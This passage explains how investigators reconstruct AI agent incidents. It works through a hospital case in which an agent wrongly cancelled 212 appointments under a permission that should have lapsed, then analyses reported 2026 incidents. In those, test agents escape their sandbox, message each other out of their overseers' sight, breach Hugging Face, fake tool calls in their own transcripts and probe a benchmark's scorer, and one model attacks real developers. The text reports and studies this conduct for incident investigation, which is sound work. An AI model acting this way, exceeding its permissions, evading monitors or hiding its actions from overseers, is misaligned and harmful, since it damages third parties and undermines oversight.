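The main argument against wider reporting duties is the workload. Sidhu and colleagues point out that more reports mean more work for the companies that write them and the authorities that receive them, especially if people have to review each one. A regulator flooded with reports of minor failures could overlook a serious one. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, stresses "timely notification of actionable information to the right sets of actors", which suggests a more selective approach than reporting everything. The argument for wider duties is that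 some harms look trivial individually and become serious only in aggregate, so a high reporting threshold would hide them.

Wider duties to keep evidence raise a different objection, which is that they expose more users' data for longer. But they create little work for regulators, who need not read a log unless an investigation requires it, so a law could set a high threshold for reporting incidents and a lower one for preserving records. Under such a law, the hospital would not have had to tell a regulator about the three wrong cancellations of 27 February, but it would have had to keep the logs of them.

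## Reconstructing an incident from the records

By mid-March, the hospital's investigators have the activity log, the permission record, the support desk's tickets, the risk-assumption register and the snapshot of the bookings. They can turn these into an explanation in six steps:

1. Merge the records into one timeline, with every time in UTC and a source for every entry.
2. Mark the gaps and the uncertain times.
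3. Find the first departure from intended operation, which may come well before the harm.
4. List the rival causes before testing any of them, so that the first plausible one does not end the search.
5. Test each cause against a record or an experiment that could prove it wrong.
6. State the confidence in each finding, and what evidence would change it.

### The hospital's timeline

| Time (UTC) | Event | Source | Precision |
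|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | The agent goes live; a clerk must approve every cancellation | Permission record, register | Date only |
| 24 February, 08:00 | The agent gains the right to cancel without approval until 27 February, 18:00 | Change entry | Exact |
| 26 February, evening | The migration puts the eye and fracture clinics' bookings in one list | Database history | Between 19:00 and 23:00 |
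| 27 February, 10:52 | The agent cancels three genuine bookings | Activity log | Exact |
| 27 February, 11:25 | A clerk reports the three cancellations | Email | To the minute |
| 27 February, 14:05 | A technician closes the ticket as user error | Ticket | To the minute |
| 27 February, 18:00 | The temporary right should end, but the software keeps it | Change entry, account settings | Exact |
| 3 March, 09:13:02 | The booking desk asks the agent to "clear" duplicates | Activity log | Exact |
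| 3 March, 09:13:20 | The model receives 1,904 rows and asks to cancel 212 bookings | Activity log | Start of the call only |
| 3 March, 09:14:00 | The permission check allows the request | Activity log | Exact |
| 3 March, 09:14:01 | The booking system cancels 212 appointments | Activity log, booking database | Exact; both sources agree |
| 3 March, 09:16 | A clerk clicks "Acknowledge" | Interface log | To the minute |
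| 3 March, 09:40 | The outpatient manager recognises the danger | Manager's account, telephone log | Within a few minutes |
| 3 March, 10:00 | An administrator removes the right | Permission record | To the minute |

The migration's time is vague, but the order of events is still clear because those on either side of it are hours away. The log records only when each model call started, so the model may have spent the forty seconds before the permission check writing its reasoning and 212 booking numbers. Investigators can check this by timing the same call when they run the agent again.

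The agent first departed from intended operation at 10:52 on 27 February, when it cancelled three bookings that were not old copies. The permission granted on 24 February was authorised, but only for removing old copies of transferred bookings, and it was due to end seven hours after the cancellations. An investigation that began with the morning of 3 March could easily have blamed the leftover permission alone and missed that the agent had already made the same mistake while the permission was still valid.

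### Rival causes

Investigators often think of an attack first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list several kinds, including poisoned training data and planted instructions, but they also include the possibility that a model worked as built and still did harm. For the hospital, the list might look like this:

| Possible cause | Evidence to look for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two people share a patient number | Each cancelled booking has a partner that belongs to someone else | True of all 212, and of the three on 27 February |
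| Someone planted an instruction | Text addressed to the agent in the rows it received | None in 1,904 rows |
| The agent's memory held a misleading note | The note in the model's assembled input | No notes in the input |
| The model or system prompt changed | A new version shortly before 27 February | No change to the prompt; the provider reports the same model since January |
| The scaffolding altered the request | A difference between the requested and executed calls | The calls match |
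| The word "clear" was ambiguous | Fewer attempts when the request says "propose cancelling" | Not yet tested |
| The approval safeguard had lapsed | No other active grant that would allow the call | Only the February grant allowed it |

The hospital can rule out a memory note because it can read the model's whole input, but it has only the provider's word that the model did not change.

The shared patient numbers fit what happened on both days, but so far this is only a correlation. The agent might have cancelled the bookings for another reason that happened to apply to the same patients. To find out, investigators have to change the numbers and see what the agent does.

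### Replaying the decision

In a replay, investigators run a system again on preserved inputs, which they may leave unchanged or alter. The provider has kept the old model, so the investigators use it with the prompt, request and settings from 3 March. They replace `cancel_bookings` with a dummy tool that records each call without cancelling anything. Before they start, they define an attempt as a call to cancel at least one genuine booking.

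They run the agent 20 times with the original list, then 20 times with a corrected list in which each person has a different patient number.

| List | Runs with an attempt | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 of 20 | 85% | 64% to 95% |
| Corrected | 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 16% |

The interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well. These figures come from the Wilson formula, which suits small samples:

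**Interval = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)**

Here *p* is the share of runs with an attempt, *n* is the number of runs, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. When there are no attempts, the upper limit reduces to z² ÷ (n + z²). For 20 runs, that is 3.84 ÷ 23.84, or about 16%.

Repeated runs are necessary because a model's output is partly random. If the agent attempts the cancellations in 85% of runs with the original list, an investigator who replays that list only once has a 15% chance of seeing no attempt, and might wrongly rule out the patient numbers as the cause. Running each list only once could also lead the investigator to wrongly blame the patient numbers. If the agent attempted the cancellations half the time with either list, there would be a one in four chance of seeing an attempt with the original list and none with the corrected one.

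If the correction had no effect, the chance that all 17 attempts would fall among the 20 original runs would be about one in 78 million, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the full result.

An attempt rate as high as 16% would still be consistent with seeing no attempts in 20 runs, so this result does not prove that the agent is safe with a corrected list. Getting the upper limit below 5% would take 73 runs without an attempt.

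The intervals also cover only random variation between runs, not differences between the replay and the real morning, such as a change in the provider's servers or a model that recognises the dummy tool as a test. The correction may also have had a side effect, for instance if the new numbers were longer. To check, the investigators can run a third list that uses the new number format but keeps the collisions. If the attempts return, the change in format did not stop them.

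### Why the lapsed safeguard is also a cause

In the replay, the agent sends requests to cancel genuine bookings whether or not a clerk has to approve the cancellations, because the permission check comes after the model's decision. Replaying the model therefore cannot show what the missing approval contributed to the incident.

The investigators can test the check separately by submitting the request for 212 cancellations twice in a copy of the booking system. The software holds the request for a clerk when the agent has the permissions it should have had on 3 March, but carries it out when the agent has the permissions it actually had. Because the check follows fixed rules, one run with each set of permissions is enough if the copy uses the same software version as in the incident.

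| | Approval required | Approval not required |
|---|---|---|
| **Original list** | The agent usually attempts the cancellations, and a clerk can refuse | The agent usually attempts them, and they take effect |
| **Corrected list** | No attempts in 20 runs | No attempts in 20 runs |

The harm on 3 March required both the confusing list and the missing approval step. Correcting the patient numbers would remove this trigger, but the approval step would still be missing when the next data error occurred. Restoring the approval step alone would leave clerks to catch 212 wrong proposals at once.

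It is less certain that a clerk would have caught them, because a busy clerk might have approved the list in bulk. The evidence supports a finding that the lapse removed the chance to stop the cancellations. To conclude that a clerk would have stopped them, the hospital would need to know how often its clerks had rejected wrong proposals.

### What each level of access supports

Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade the conclusions in their invented case of the fraudulent financial adviser according to who could examine what:

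- The provider has white-box access. It uses the training data to trace the agent's behaviour to poisoned examples, and its finding has high confidence.
- The advisory firm has grey-box access. It shows that a suspicious document in the agent's search data does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and that the policy checks ran as configured. This finding has medium confidence.
- The regulator has black-box access. It can demonstrate a pattern of harmful advice by studying a substitute model, but it cannot tell whether the cause lay in the model or its inputs. Its conclusion has low confidence.

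Even white-box methods usually give indications rather than proof. Techniques that trace an output to training examples are approximate in large models, and outsiders may struggle to reproduce the results.

Grading a whole investigation by its access would be too crude, because the findings depend on different records. The hospital's investigators have grey-box access, plus the provider's help with the replay, and can grade each finding separately:

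| Finding | Confidence | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cancelled 212 genuine bookings without approval | High | An earlier approval in a system nobody has searched |
| The leftover permission let the cancellations through | High | Another active grant with the same effect |
| Shared patient numbers led the agent to attempt them | High for this model and list | Attempts that disappear in the third list, with the collisions intact |
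| A proper check of the clerk's ticket would have prevented the harm | Medium | Evidence on how staff handled similar tickets |
| The model disregarded the clinic names because of its training | Unknown | The provider's tests of the model's internal workings |

Investigators can make both findings about approval with high confidence without inspecting the model itself. A regulator with only the patients' complaints and the agent's messages could establish that genuine appointments had disappeared, but could not distinguish between most of the listed causes.

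### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

A real case tested the same method much more severely. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. At first, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew that the agents were OpenAI's.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, which did most of the damage. The agents got out through previously unknown flaws in a shared service that supplied software packages, and they also used that service to leave each other messages. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

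Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Its records showed that an autonomous agent system had carried out the entire attack, but not whose system it was. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the company used AI to reconstruct the events. Safety guardrails on the frontier models it tried first blocked the analysis of malware, so it switched to another model, GLM. An organisation that plans to investigate with AI should test beforehand whether its tools can analyse such material.

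OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI to its own agents, though nothing yet connected them with Hugging Face. The connection came from comparing records on 20 July:

- Among files the agents had stored in an outside account, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials. When it asked Hugging Face to cancel them, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two during its own response.
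- The network name of OpenAI's package service appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
- So did the outside account that the agents had used for storage.

The matching credentials alone would have been weak evidence, because two intruders can steal or find the same password. The network name pointed to OpenAI's systems, and the shared storage account tied both sets of records to the same operation. Neither company could have made all three matches from its own logs.

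### Warnings before the intrusion

OpenAI's report describes several earlier signs:

| Date | What staff or monitoring noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent use the improvised message board, and saw agents reach the internet against the rules | None described |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents probing the internal network; responders traced this to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
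| 4–5 July | The package service failed under the agents' traffic; responders found that someone had gained administrator control | OpenAI took the service offline, saved its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A monitoring tool detected unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC |

The alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came 22 days after 27 June, and the first effective action came five and a half hours after the alert. As at the hospital, most of the delay came before anyone with authority recognised the danger. The people who responded on 27 June knew about the message board, but OpenAI writes that its existence and significance were not apparent in early July to the leaders responsible for incident response.

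OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. To judge the decision of 27 June fairly, investigators would also need to know how many similar alerts had proved harmless.

The earliest known event in the incident has moved from 8 May to 20 April. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (Willison, 2026) summarises a talk in early August in which OpenAI said that an agent discovered on 8 May that it could write files to the package service. The narrative in OpenAI's later report also begins on 8 May, but the table at the end lists a file that agents wrote on 20 April. OpenAI rightly calls this the earliest confirmed instance, because an older one may have left no trace.

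### What the clean-up removed

After the failure of 4 July, OpenAI replaced the package service with a fresh copy. OpenAI attested that the switch on 6 July erased every message on the earlier board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

Some of that evidence probably survives elsewhere. OpenAI had saved the old service's storage the day before, and its report quotes a message from 12 May. But Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the switch. They had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps took place between 26 June and 6 July, the days just before the agents built the board they used in the attack.

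OpenAI handled the outside storage account more carefully, with a process to preserve the files before removing them from public view. Agents could have tampered with the second message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because they had already gained administrator rights over the systems that held it. Wijk and colleagues found no successful deletions in the transcripts they searched, but they had no transcripts from 19 July, when tampering would have been easiest.

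### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' reasoning, and the contents of the main message board. From these they estimated that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on the research model.

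The investigators' access improved because they questioned the data. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen this way overstates the share of agents that took part, because agents that read the board but did not join the attack are less likely to be included. On their third visit, the investigators received 1,196 transcripts, selected by whether the agent had used the board at all. They tested this set by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the set included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, although many individual transcripts had small gaps.

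The transcripts did not include times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed them and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. Until their last visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages referred to a stage of the project, but it was usually the name of one agent that was assigning work to hundreds of others.

Several limits remained:

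- **The main model.** OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model, and said that even its own researchers could not use it. Nobody could replay its decisions. Locking away a dangerous model is reasonable, and the weights still exist, so a supervised replay may be possible later.
- **The scope.** OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or how well the company responded.
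- **The analysis.** The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they used about $400,000 worth of AI analysis, mostly by GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the incident. One of its summaries failed to make clear that an agent's deceptive code change was malicious, and another analysis missed a large amount of data.
- **The publication.** OpenAI could remove non-public information. The investigators wrote that, except where they noted it, the removals did not affect their conclusions.

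These limits are serious, but OpenAI had no duty to accept outside investigators and, as Platformer points out, was not required to publish this level of detail.

### Where the two reports disagree

Comparing two reports on the same events raises questions that a reader of only one could miss. The most important is whether the transcripts accurately record what the agents did. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had faked a tool call, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another.

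Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read some other record, but Wijk and colleagues believed they had the authoritative transcripts. All the fakes they found were small, obvious tests, and they argue that serious tampering would probably have left some intermediate cases too. The argument is fair, though their automated search missed at least one fake they already knew about. Comparing the 96 transcripts with a log outside the agents' reach would settle the question.

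The reports also differ on motive. OpenAI says the attack was an attempt to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked. Their evidence is stronger, because within hours of setting up the board the agents had worked out how to generate the answers, but they did not submit them. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. Hiding the solutions better would not have removed their motive for studying the scoring software.

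Impossible tasks were probably another cause. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Time could also explain this difference, because agents spend longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that agents with more time to reason were more likely to use the board. To separate the two explanations, investigators would need a replay that gave agents equal time on possible and impossible tasks.

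OpenAI did run one experiment with altered conditions, using the instructions and surrounding software from its public products. It found that the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold. This is good evidence that the setting mattered, but OpenAI changed the instructions and software together, so the result does not show which helped.

The company also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Researchers can check such a claim well, because a monitor processes old transcripts exactly as it would have at the time. Rerunning the monitor does not show how staff would have responded to the alert. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff received an alert and let the test continue.

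### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, during a test that gave agents access to the open internet. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Most of these involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which submitted malicious code to a real software project. At that rate, repeating the test once would most likely not have reproduced the behaviour.

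The reasoning traces suggested that the agent had targeted real developers by mistake. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent considered whether its surroundings were real and decided they probably were, but still seemed to treat the developers as part of the exercise. If that confusion caused the attack, telling the model the truth about its surroundings should make such attacks rarer.

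In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack. Investigators could test the explanation that the traces suggest by replaying the scenario in a sealed environment. They would run it with and without a sentence telling the model that the developers are real people outside the test, and compare how often it attacks.

Such a replay would need many more runs than the hospital's, because at a rate of 10 in 122, a batch of 20 runs has nearly a one in five chance of containing no attack. A clear fall in the rate would support the explanation, but an unchanged rate would be weaker evidence against it, because the model might treat the added sentence as part of the fiction.

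### Traces without a known model or operator

AISI knew which models it had run and what it had told them, but outsiders often start without either piece of information. *Incident Investigations*, by the non-profit research group Transluce, collects cases that the group and its volunteers reconstructed from traces on the public internet. Several came from urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses and publishes the results.

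Such traces can reveal a lot about the task. In one case from October 2026, the investigators found two sets of requests that used public web services to analyse a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner. They matched these to a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. One of the agents had spread its code across 42 web addresses. In another case, the requests searched five historical newspaper archives. Transluce describes this only as a possible new task for agents. The model and operator remain unknown in both cases.

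In a third case, Transluce had a little more information. The agents were working on public benchmark runs, and Transluce could name the models, which included versions of MiniMax, GLM and Grok. It reported that the agents had tried to get past bot checks and to register with the US Environmental Protection Agency, but that it had not established a successful bypass. That wording is more accurate than "the agents failed", because evidence of a success may be on a server that only the agency can examine.

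Without the operator's instructions, nobody can tell whether the agent acted as intended. A person may have told it to search the archives in exactly that way, or it may have improvised after something blocked it. Such traces are most useful for searching companies' own records. An AI developer that received the 42 addresses and the request times could look for them in its activity logs, and a match would identify the model, the instructions and someone who could explain them.
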